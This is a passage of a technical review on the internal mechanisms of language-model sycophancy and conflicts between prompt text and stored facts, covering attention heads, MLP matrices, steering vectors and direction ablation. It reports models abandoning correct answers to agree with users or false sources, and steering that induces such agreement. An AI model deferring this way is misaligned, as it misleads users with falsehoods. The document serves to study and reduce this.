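A few early attention heads carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which Llama always agreed with the user, and restoring the output of four of these heads reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where restoring ten reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

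These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. Copying their output into a run on an unrelated question promoted the first question's answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of the later heads that retrieve answers. The heads also do more than copy a letter. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it, eight of the ten most important heads were the same. Eight of ten were also the same for free-form trivia questions with no options.

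The answer normally becomes readable at the last token from layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Joswin and colleagues saw the hinted letter take over. The user's opinion is already present by then, and the model retrieves the wrong option in place of the right one, so "erased" is a poor description even of a single run. Some overwriting may still occur, since the probes could apparently read the correct letter in Gemma before the drop.

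Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of the user's opinion without weakening retrieval. Seven of the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These ten heads had more than twice the effect in the chat model that they had in the base model, while the ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both.

### Attention to the wrong option

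A model could retrieve the wrong option because a head attends to the wrong place, or because it attends to the right place but copies the wrong information. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities, using passages that argue for a wrong option instead of a one-line opinion. In Llama 3, the head L17H24 had the largest effect on the answer. It copies whichever option it attends to, and a passage that persuades the model shifts the head's attention from the correct option to the one the passage supports.

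The researchers then replaced only this head's attention weights with those from a run with a neutral passage, leaving its value vectors unchanged. The probability of the correct option rose by 42.1 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's whole output raised it by 47.3 points, so the attention weights account for almost nine tenths of the head's effect.

They could also cause the shift by adding one particular direction to an option's key in the most influential heads, which made the models choose that option more often. Adding the same direction to the values had a negligible effect. This attention rerouting leads to a wrong answer on questions the model can answer correctly. The refusal vector, by contrast, kept most of its effect when Cheng and colleagues froze attention.

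All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is in the prompt and a head only has to attend to it. A model that answers freely must also retrieve the fact from its weights. The trivia result suggests that the same heads bring in the user's opinion when the model answers freely, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the model then fails to attend to the fact.

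### A few heads or a single matrix

Other researchers disagree with one another about the best place to intervene. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions, then replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Linear probes on the residual stream, the MLPs or a small set of middle-layer heads could detect whether the model had given in. Probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate.

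Steering worked well only in the attention heads. It reduced the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, and Gemma's from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering the MLPs or residual stream lowered Llama's share only to about 44%, no better than random vectors. In one example, Gemma correctly answered that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, but retracted this when challenged. With steering, it apologised but kept the correct answer.

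Genadi and colleagues steered attention heads that attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt, and they suggest that steering works by reducing this attention. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they added vectors to the heads' outputs, which each head computes after its attention weights. They also measured attention from the model's apology and second answer, by which point the model had often already given in to the user.

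Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, instead traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each part detects one input direction v, writes one output direction u, and has a strength σ. Reducing the strongest part of the chosen matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and amplifying it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the behaviour is spread over many parts of the weights and the edit failed. According to *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a companion paper by Noël, the right layer can be identified from the weights alone, but strong compression there also affects the model's other abilities. Some of the largest reductions may therefore come with a less capable model.

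This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found that restoring any single MLP's output had far less effect than restoring a few heads, but the two methods detect different things. Patching replaces only what differs between a run with pressure and one without, so it will miss an MLP that pushes towards agreement on every prompt. Shrinking the matrix will remove that push. An MLP could thus set how readily a model agrees in general, and the heads could carry the particular answer it agrees with. Researchers could test this by compressing Noël's matrix and checking whether the heads return their attention to the correct option.

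The studies of Llama 3 and 3.1 fit together as stages of one process. Heads around layer 12 bring in the user's opinion, a head at layer 17 retrieves the option the user favours, and over the next few layers that option overtakes the correct one. The heads that Genadi and colleagues found probably belong to a different process, because "are you sure?" doesn't name an answer to retrieve. When Chen and colleagues tested this kind of challenge, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

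The best place to steer a behaviour isn't necessarily where it arises. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding sycophancy directions induces sycophancy, but removing them changes it by less than 7%.

### Giving way when unsure

A model that adopts the user's wrong opinion may have been unsure of its own answer. The opinion would then decide between answers the model rated about equally likely, and there might be no stored fact to suppress. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that deferring is reasonable.

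Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how much of the yielding uncertainty explains. They asked seven models ten-option questions on medicine, economics and business, usually 100 times each, and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples in which the model chose option a. If all 100 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two options, H is 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. The researchers then asked a four-option version of the question, suggested a further option that was always wrong, and recorded how often the model switched to it. The table gives the average percentage for the seven models.

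| Questions | All | Certain (H = 0) | Uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer 7.0% of the time when it was certain and 77.2% when it was uncertain. Models also switched more often when the user suggested an option they sometimes chose on their own. But leaving out every uncertain question lowers the average switching rate by only 2 to 3 points, so uncertainty can't account for most of the switching.

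A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and Guo and colleagues counted every switch, including switches from one wrong answer to another. Their rates for questions the model was certain about therefore include some cases where there was no correct answer to lose. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring each model to choose the correct option through several rearrangements, but they did not sample repeated answers to measure how sure it was. Nobody has yet combined the two methods by tracing the layers separately for facts that a model gets right every time and facts that it gets right only more than half the time.

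## False text in the prompt against a stored fact

A passage in the prompt can lead a model to contradict a fact it has stored even when the user expresses no opinion, as in the earlier example of a text that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Search-based assistants depend on this compliance because the documents they retrieve may be newer than the facts in their weights.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It also cites a study of six models in which, in over 60% of cases, even an unrelated passage made them disregard the answer they had learned. Comparing a prompt that contains a false passage with the bare question therefore combines the effect of the false claim with the effect of adding any text.

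### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where in the network the two answers compete. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J only on countries whose capitals the model could name unaided, and put one false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before each question. Then they blocked the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time.

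When GPT-2 XL answered from its weights, blocking attention to the false capital made the true answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore contributed to both answers, because the country's name in it also prompted the model to recall the real capital.

Different heads in the middle and late layers moved the two answers to the last token. Jin and colleagues call the heads that promote the stored answer "memory heads" and those that promote the passage's answer "context heads". Setting the output of selected context heads to zero raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing memory heads instead raised the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. So the models could still recall most of the capitals they had failed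 to state, which means this was suppression in the sense defined earlier.

Removing the heads had less effect on other kinds of fact. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using facts about capitals, and on a dataset about countries, removing context heads from GPT-2 XL raised the share of stored answers only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

### Heads that push the false answer down

A model can also reach the true answer by lowering the logit of the false one. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false word in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the total push towards the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false word, here "Google", and lowered its logit.

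Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues changed the weights after the softmax, so the heads' attention to other tokens stayed the same. A head that lowers the logit of "Google" by 1 with an attention weight of 0.15 would lower it by 5 with a weight of 0.75. More attention to a false word can therefore help a model state the fact, if the attention comes from heads that lower that word's logit.

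Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) reproduced the main results but found problems with the data. The GPT-2 prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model completed correctly, but it completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 correctly. After they filtered the prompts again, the same edit still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. However, many prompts were about who made a product whose name includes the maker, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subject areas, the model still favored the false word after the edit.

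Rewording the prompt worked about as well as editing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer half the time with no edit. Combining the question with the edit nearly eliminated replies that repeated the false word from the prompt, but more than 1,300 of the 4,329 replies then gave neither that word nor the true answer. Lowering the false word's score doesn't guarantee that the model will state the stored fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the one head that strongly favoured the false word, or boosting the two that most opposed it, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%.

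The same attention head can favor the stored fact in one prompt and the false answer in another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts containing a coherent paragraph that supported the same false answer. In Gemma 2B, switching off head L9H3 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

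Combining edits didn't reliably help either. With the paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14. A label such as "memory head" describes what a head does in one kind of prompt, and a vector that acts through such heads may have the opposite effect in another kind.

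### Steering a model to follow the passage

Developers sometimes want a model to answer from a document rather than from facts stored in its weights. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for this purpose in *ContextFocus*. They recorded the last token's activations on two prompts for each of 1,501 questions. The first prompt contained an instruction to answer from the context, a passage with a false answer, and the question, while the second contained only the question. They subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's and averaged the differences over all the questions to get the vector.

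They used 20 wordings of the instruction so that the vector would not depend on one phrase. To choose a layer, they steered at each layer on 200 other questions and kept the one where the model gave the passage's answer most often, which was layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. During the tests, they multiplied the vector by 2 and added it to the tokens after the prompt.

Without the vector, Llama often corrected the passage even though it had been instructed to answer from it. When a passage described the basketball player Kyle Korver as a center, the unsteered model replied that he was a shooting guard. With the vector added, it called him "a skilled center". On single-fact questions from the ConFiQA benchmark, the vector raised the share of replies with the passage's answer from 35.3% to 70.9% and lowered the share with the original, true answer from 32.3% to 9.3%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama,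 steering raised the share of passage answers from 47.3% to 65.9% and lowered the share of original answers from 36.3% to 14.4%.

In the smaller model, the vector lowered original answers by 23 points and raised passage answers by about 36 points. The drop is the better estimate of how often the vector suppressed a stored fact, because the unsteered model gave those original answers despite the false passage. Part of the rise came from replies that had counted as neither answer, so that part may not have replaced a stored fact.

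Both the passage and the instruction contributed to the vector. On a second dataset, Llama gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time without steering. A vector that isolated the effect of the passage raised this to 67.0%, one that isolated the effect of the instruction to 64.0%, and the combined vector to 75.4%.

Changing the prompt had nearly the same effect as steering on single-fact questions. When the prompt attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the unsteered model gave the passage's answer 70.4% of the time. But reporting Bob's opinion correctly doesn't contradict a stored fact, so this result is weaker evidence of suppression.

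Stronger steering eventually made the model incoherent. With a multiplier of 4, passage answers fell to 24.3%, and more than half of the replies were noticeably repetitive. The original answers still appeared in only 5.0% of replies.

Anand and colleagues measured the model's answers but not its attention. They added the vector only after the prompt, so the keys and values of the passage and the question did not change. The vector could still have shifted attention by changing the queries of the reply tokens, or it could have acted mostly through values and MLPs, as the refusal vector did.

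### Steering towards the passage or away from it

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used a better-matched comparison to build a vector that works in both directions. Both sentences in each pair contained the same false answer, but only one was relevant to the question. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, the relevant sentence placed it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one said the Americas were a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the mean activation with the irrelevant sentences minus the mean with the relevant ones.

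Both prompts contain a passage, so the vector should represent more than the presence of added text. Adding the vector should make the false answer look irrelevant, and subtracting it should make an answer in a vague sentence look relevant.

The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly from its weights but got wrong after an authoritative false sentence. Adding 30 times the vector to the false answer's tokens in an early layer restored the true answer for 66% of one set of questions in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 74% in T5Gemma 2B and 25% in the smaller OLMo 2 1B. Making a model copy from the prompt was easier. It took only 3 times the vector in the opposite direction, worked at several positions in the prompt, and barely affected fluency.

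In Gemma, steering the false answer's tokens brought the true answer back. It also reduced the attention those tokens received in later layers and increased attention to the subject of the question. Steering the subject or the last token also made the model copy the false answer less, but did not bring the true answer back.

Here the steering seems to shift attention in a way that helps the model state a stored fact instead of preventing it. But adding a vector 30 times the average difference between the two kinds of sentence may make the false word unreadable, so that the model answers as if the sentence weren't there. The sharp rise in perplexity under this steering is consistent with such damage. Adding a random vector of the same length to the same tokens would test this explanation. Repeating the steering with attention frozen would show whether the recovery of the fact depends on the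 change in attention.

### Two accounts of the hidden state

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, treat the false text as the source of a steering vector. They compare the model's final activations with and without the text and examine how the difference lowers the correct answer's score. They conclude that the stored fact stays intact but the model bypasses it.

They sampled 150 questions each from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that test, and added several kinds of text that presented a wrong answer as correct or preferred. This gave 1,500 trials, which they ran on Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM 4 9B. They kept a trial only if the model answered correctly without the false text and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. They don't report how many trials passed this filter. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

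For each remaining trial, they took the residual stream at the last token in every layer. If x_base is this vector without the false text and x_new the vector with it, the difference is

Δ = x_new − x_base

With the stream normalised and constants left out, the logit of an answer y is

L(y) = ⟨x / ‖x‖, w_y⟩

where w_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for that answer and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Only the direction of x affects the logit, since division by ‖x‖ removes its length.

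Zhang and Lin's first hypothesis is dilution. Suppose the false text adds a vector pointing towards the wrong answer and perpendicular to both x_base and the correct answer's vector. The component of the stream along the correct answer stays the same while the whole stream gets longer. After normalisation, the correct answer's logit is

L_new = L_base / √(1 + (‖Δ‖ / ‖x_base‖)²)

The factor multiplying L_base equals the norm ratio γ = ‖x_base‖ / ‖x_new‖, so dilution predicts a γ well below 1.

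The second hypothesis, orthogonal interference, is that the false text turns the hidden state away from the correct answer. They test this with the cosine between Δ and the correct answer's vector, taking a value near −1 to mean direct suppression and a value near 0 to mean that the model bypasses the truth. The table gives their average cosines, with the typical size for random vectors added for comparison.

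| Model | Norm ratio γ | Cosine of Δ with the correct answer | Dimensions | Typical random cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 | 2,560 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.978 | −0.060 | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| GLM 4 9B | 1.06 | −0.146 | 4,096 | 0.016 |

In all three models, the correct answer's logit fell sharply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers, often from a clearly positive value to around zero or below. Zhang and Lin reject dilution as a general explanation because only Llama's stream grew. They argue that the cosines support the second hypothesis because they are close to 0 rather than −1.

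### Why the small cosines matter

Rejecting dilution is right, and the case against it is even stronger than stated. In Llama, a ratio of 0.978 would reduce a logit of 10 only to 9.78. In the other two models, the stream got slightly shorter, which would raise a positive logit.

But a perpendicular push can't explain the collapse either. Without assuming anything about the direction of Δ, the new logit is exactly

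L_new = γ L_base + ‖Δ‖ ‖w‖ cos θ / ‖x_new‖

where w is the correct answer's vector and θ is the angle between w and Δ. If Δ were truly perpendicular to w, the second term would be zero, leaving Llama with about 98% of its original logit and GLM with about 106%. The collapse must therefore come from the part of Δ that points against the correct answer. The false text does turn the hidden state, but the turn lowers this logit because it is partly directed against the answer.

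The measured cosines are small but not negligible. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude around 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for Qwen and slightly less for the others. The average measured cosines are all negative, with magnitudes roughly four to nine times as large as this.

A cosine of −1 is also an unrealistic standard for suppression, because the false text would have to do nothing except subtract the correct answer's vector. The text must also change the activations to represent the wrong answer and everything else it adds. If Δ contains one unit directly against the correct answer and seven units in perpendicular directions, its cosine is −1/√50, or about −0.14. A cosine close to GLM's can therefore occur even when Δ includes a direct subtraction of the answer.

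Such a subtraction can remove nearly all of the correct answer's score. Suppose x_base has length 10 and a cosine of 0.15 with w, which has length 1. Its component along w is 1.5. If Δ also has length 10 and a cosine of −0.146 with w, it contributes −1.46, leaving 0.04. If Δ also points partly against x_base, the stream can still have length 10 afterwards, and the logit would then fall by 97% with a norm ratio of exactly 1.

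Subtracting the correct answer's own direction from the state can lower that answer's logit. Zhang and Lin dismiss direct subtraction because of a proof that covers only shrinking the whole state. They correctly show that if Δ = −βx_base, with β less than 1, normalisation cancels the change and every logit stays the same. For a state x = (3, 4) and an answer direction w = (1, 0), the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. Halving x gives (1.5, 2) and leaves the logit at 0.6. Subtracting 2w from x gives (1, 4), which lowers the logit to 1/√17, or about 0.24.

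The two operations are equivalent only if x_base points along w, as Zhang and Lin assume. Their own averages make this assumption implausible. If it held for GLM, adding a vector with a cosine of −0.146 could shorten the stream by at most about 1%, but the norm ratio of 1.06 means the stream shortened by almost 6%. Under the same assumption, Llama's measured averages imply that the logit would fall by only about 4%.

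They also report that the cosine explains most of the variation in how far the logit fell, with an R² of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is stronger evidence for the role of the negative component than for bypassing. The relationship is partly built in, because the cosine appears in the formula for the new logit.

The negative cosines don't prove that the effect is specific to the correct answer. Because activations are not random, Δ might have a similar cosine with many unrelated words, and Zhang and Lin don't report that comparison. They also track only the correct answer's logit, while the model's choice depends on the gaps between logits. Measuring Δ against the difference between the wrong and correct answers' vectors would address this. Running the models with an unrelated passage would show how much of Δ comes from the false claim.

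### Whether the model still retrieves the fact

Intervening earlier in the network, at the name of the question's subject, gives stronger evidence about suppression. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They gave each model a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked a question that identified the subject by name or with a picture. They kept only cases where the model recognised the subject and knew the fact. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a picture.

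Their explanation is that the model recognises a name early enough for the false statement to interfere with recall, but recognises a picture too late. To test this, they blocked the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, which shifted the balance between the two answers strongly towards the stored one. They then kept the block but restored the MLP outputs at the name to their values without the block. This removed most of the shift in all three models.

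Attention to the false statement therefore affects the answer largely by changing the MLPs' output at the subject's name, where these MLPs normally help retrieve the fact. Switching them off made little difference to the answers about named subjects, which suggests that they were contributing little to either the true or the false answer, rather than promoting the false one. In these models, the false text seems to weaken recall itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stored fact stays fully active and is only bypassed.

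A comparison with the unembedding vectors can also miss how a model uses a passage. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) isolated the 5% of directions in the residual stream that have the weakest effect on the logits. In layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the activations' components along these directions among the tokens of each prompt. This reduced the share of questions in one dataset on which Qwen3 8B preferred the false passage's answer from 88% to 22%. A control shuffle along other directions reduced it only to 81%. On questions without a passage, the main shuffle lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%.

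A change along these directions would have a cosine near zero with any answer's vector, but later layers could still use it to select an answer. Disrupting the directions made the true answer and an unrelated but plausible one more likely by nearly the same amount, so it did not specifically restore the stored fact.

The geometry of the last token can show whether its state favours an answer and whether the false text moved it towards or away from that answer, but not how the state came about. In the numerical example, the final state had a component of 0.04 along the correct answer. The model might have retrieved the fact in full, with a component of 1.5, and then subtracted 1.46, or it might have retrieved almost nothing. Both processes could produce the same final vector, with the same length and the same cosine with the correct answer.

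The cosine also cannot show whether the fact survives in the weights. Zhang and Lin's filter is better evidence, because it kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false text. Unless a correct answer was a lucky guess, the false text suppressed the fact rather than erasing it, whatever the cosine. To test whether the model also retrieved the fact when the false text was present, researchers could repeat Paraselli and colleagues' intervention on Zhang and Lin's models, using questions about named subjects.

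## Removing the agreement direction to see whether the correct answer returns

If a direction in a model's activations keeps the model from stating a fact it has stored, removing that direction should bring back the correct answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this on trivia questions with a note in the prompt endorsing a wrong answer. Ablating one direction in Qwen3.5 27B cut the share of wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. The same procedure had almost no effect in Gemma 4.

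### Endorsements from a source and from a user

Each prompt gave a question and two options, and asked for the answer in one short sentence. Kumar and Chopra compared this prompt with versions that endorsed the wrong option. Some versions included a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is". In others, a user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers. The expert user usually had less influence. In GPT-5.4, wrong answers rose by 34.5 points when the source endorsed the wrong option and fell by 3.1 points when the user did.

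The directions come from mean activations. If μ_N is the mean without an endorsement, μ_C the mean when the source endorses the correct option and μ_W the mean when it endorses the wrong one, the authority direction is

v = (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)

scaled to length one. Including correct endorsements keeps the vector from representing wrong answers in particular. Two narrower directions use only wrong endorsements. The source direction is μ_W − μ_N, and the user direction is the same difference with the user as the endorser.

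The large fall in Qwen3.5 came from ablating the authority direction. Kumar and Chopra had first removed the part of it that lay along the difference between the model acting as its usual assistant and the model playing other characters, so a change of persona can't explain the result. The same ablation lowered wrong answers by 29.5 percentage points in OLMo 2, 19.4 in OLMo 3.1 and 15.9 in GPT-OSS. The choice of layer seems to matter a great deal. In a control experiment, ablating a slightly trimmed version of the direction two layers further into the model lowered GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers from 57.0% to 5.0%.

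Removing the direction moved Gemma 4 only from 58.7% to 55.8%, although the source's note had overturned 63% of its correct answers. Gemma's activations moved further along the fitted direction as the note's wording grew more authoritative, so the direction tracks the endorsement, but it doesn't control whether Gemma follows the endorsement.

Kumar and Chopra also removed the source and user directions separately. The table shows how much the share of wrong answers changed, in percentage points.

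| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction barely reduced deference to a source, so a model that has learned not to defer to its users may still defer to a false document. But in OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. A standard sycophancy vector of the kind Panickssery and colleagues built had little effect on either kind of agreement. Even with its layer and strength tuned for each model, it lowered agreement with the wrong source by 3 to 17 points and with the wrong user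 by less than 3.

These differences are surprising because the source and user directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.90 in every model, and in GPT-OSS it is 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement and that the small remaining part depends on who gives it.

Another possible explanation is geometric. Removing one of two nearly parallel directions can have a very different effect from removing the other, depending on what else the activation contains. Suppose the source direction is (1, 0) and the user direction is (0.995, 0.1). For an activation of (2, −15), removing the source direction reduces the first coordinate to 0. Removing the user direction reduces it only to about 1.5, because the large negative second coordinate cancels most of the activation's component along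 that direction.

A further experiment partly answers this worry. Kumar and Chopra averaged activations over the tokens of the endorsement, subtracted the user's average from the source's, and removed the component that both endorsements share. They then added the resulting vector instead of ablating, so the size of the change no longer depended on the rest of the activation. Pushing a source's endorsement towards the user's lowered compliance by 11 to 31 points across three models, and pushing a user's endorsement towards the source's raised the user's influence by 12 to 32 points. The push towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two endorsers.

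### Correct answers or merely different ones

Qwen3.5 wrote that Ophelia is a moon of Saturn when the prompt included the source's note. Ablating the authority direction restored the answer it had given without the note, Uranus. It also restored the model's earlier answers that a furlong has ten chains and that the third band of the Hungarian flag is green.

Some apparent recoveries in other models are false. After ablation, OLMo 3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a label and the correct year, 1961. The scoring program counted this as correct. GPT-OSS did the same with an actor's name.

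Even a model that always gives the correct answer after the ablation may not have recalled the fact. Both options were in the prompt, so it could name the correct one just by avoiding the one the source endorsed. Repeating the ablation with a source that endorses the correct answer, as described earlier, would settle this, but Kumar and Chopra did not do so. They found no detectable change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro or GSM8K, which is evidence against general damage, though with their small samples they could have missed a loss of 6 points or more.

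The models may never have stored some of these facts. Without an endorsement, OLMo 3.1 chose the wrong option 53.2% of the time, no better than chance, and Qwen3.5 did so 25.1% of the time. If Qwen3.5 guessed whenever it had not stored the fact, about a third of its correct answers were lucky guesses. For the rest, its result is still good evidence of suppression, because the correct answers returned without retraining and with the misleading note still in place.

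### Agreement with true claims, agreement with false claims, and praise

Removing a direction for agreement is useful only if the model can still agree with users who are right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give evidence that this is possible. They call it sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement when it repeats the correct answer, 6. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whether or not the user's answer is right.

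They kept only questions whose answers the model clearly knew, meaning that it preferred the right answer by a wide margin under several wordings and gave it in at least 80% of 50 samples. They computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference in means. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

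Part of this split between sycophantic and genuine agreement may reflect whether the statement is true more than whether the model is deferring. The model always repeats a false statement in sycophantic agreement and a true one in genuine agreement. The researchers also read the activations after the model's answer, when they could already encode whether the statement was true.

Without steering, Qwen almost never agreed with a false claim on the questions that had passed the filter. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made it agree with false claims far more often, but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. The direction was therefore keeping the model from stating facts it had stored.

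Subtracting the vector did much less on questions where the model already agreed with false claims. On a set built from TruthfulQA, Qwen agreed with 49.8% of users' false claims before steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2 points. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that steering in both directions changed sycophantic agreement about 26 times as much as genuine agreement. But genuine agreement started at only 5.8%, so it had little room to fall. Relative to their starting levels, the two rates fell by 9% and 3%, a ratio of less than 3. The figures also measure only agreement, so they don't show how often the model gave the correct answer instead.

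Sycophantic agreement may divide further into types that models represent separately. *Gotta Catch them all* describes three modes of sycophancy in wording so similar that a text classifier was right only 57.8% of the time. A linear classifier, however, separated their activations perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The degree of separation also seems to vary by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares deference on facts with deference on opinions and finds fairly distinct representations in Llama 3.1 8B but a more unified one in Gemma 3 12B.

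### A vector against sycophancy that also weakens true answers

A simpler vector was much less selective. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, took the mean activation before Llama 3 8B disagreed with a user, subtracted the mean before it agreed, and added the difference at layer 8. The test gave the model both sides of 25 topics in separate prompts. For example, one user thought cats are better than dogs and another thought the reverse. The model is deferring if it agrees with both users, but it may just prefer cats if it agrees only with the first.

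On the topics where Llama had agreed with both sides, its agreement fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But it also agreed less often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that astronauts landed on the Moon. Agreement with such statements fell by 14% in a comparison at similar starting rates, and by 20% in the breakdown by category. A test that used only the false side of each topic would have missed this, because Llama already almost never agreed that the Earth is flat.

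Buchan found that the model's activations for deferential and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, which overlapped about half as much as the directions from two random halves of the same data. But the steering vector lay almost equally along both sets of directions. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be detectable in a model's activations even when changing those activations doesn't control it.

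A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose deferential agreement has the activation (4, 2), factual agreement (4, −2) and disagreement (0, 0). The second coordinate separates the two kinds of agreement. But the mean for agreement is (4, 0), so the vector from agreement to disagreement is (−4, 0), and adding it moves the two kinds of agreement to (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both now have the same first coordinate as disagreement, though a probe can still separate them by the second. A researcher could protect factual agreement by steering only when the second coordinate is positive, but adding the same vector to every activation shifts both kinds equally.

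The example predicts equal falls, but the real falls differed widely. Buchan suggests that the difference arises as the model writes its reply, or that it lies in individual attention heads and gets blurred in the residual stream. Llama may also have started with a higher probability of agreeing with the facts. Twenty samples per statement are too few to distinguish a 99% chance of agreeing from a 99.99% chance, and a push of the same size would overturn the less probable answer first.

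The prompt had a large effect too. Buchan had originally told Llama to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, Llama agreed on the deferential topics only 5% of the time even without steering, so there was little sycophancy to remove. But the vector did more damage to factual answers under this prompt. At half the original strength, it lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of 3% under the casual prompt.

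Buchan's vector and the one from Vennemeyer and colleagues may differ because the examples used to compute them were grouped differently. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, at an early layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled agreement as true or false before computing their directions, and their steering became selective only around layer 20, where the directions had separated. Buchan's result also comes from a single compressed model. In Mistral 7B, the same method reduced deferential agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of selectivity.

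### Vectors for a skeptic and a judge

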